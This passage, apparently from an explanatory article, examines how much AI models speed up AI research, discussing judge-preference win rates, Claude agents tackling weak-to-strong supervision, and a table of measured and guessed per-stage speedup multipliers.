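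But Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64 percent of comparisons where the researcher could have done better and 20 percent where the researcher chose well, it would win half of all comparisons only if researchers could have done better in about two thirds of their decisions.

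These win rates cannot be converted into a progress multiplier because they do not measure how much time or computing power a better choice saves. A model could still be useful if it spotted a few very wasteful mistakes and researchers could tell when to take its advice.

In another test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor (0 percent) and a strong model trained on correct answers (100 percent). Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing.

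The agents proposed and ran all their own experiments, so this is evidence that AI can do more than code. However, people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents also spent ten times as many hours on the problem. The test shows that many agents can do well when experiments have a clear score, but it does not measure any speedup in choosing the problem.

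### Measured stages and remaining guesses

Few of these results fit directly into a formula that needs a multiplier for each stage.

| Stage | Best available measurement | Stage multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Randomized trials with open-source developers | 0.84 in early 2025, then 1.04–1.22 (probably too low) |
| Reviewing code | Time from first human review to merging at one company | About 0.8 for AI-written code |
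| Waiting for experiments | None | Guess |
| Analyzing results | None separate from other work | Guess |
| Choosing experiments | How often a judge prefers AI's suggestions | Guess |

The figure for reviewing code is based on AI-written pull requests taking about 20 percent longer to get through review than comparable ones. That time includes waiting, so the reviewers' work may have increased by less.

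In the ten-week research project, coding took 40 percent of the time. Making coding alone 1.22 times faster would make the whole project only 1.08 times faster, compared with 1.7 times if coding were instant. The trials predate the 2026 models, which probably make coding much faster. But a better trial of coding alone would still not measure the speedup for the other 60 percent of this project's time.
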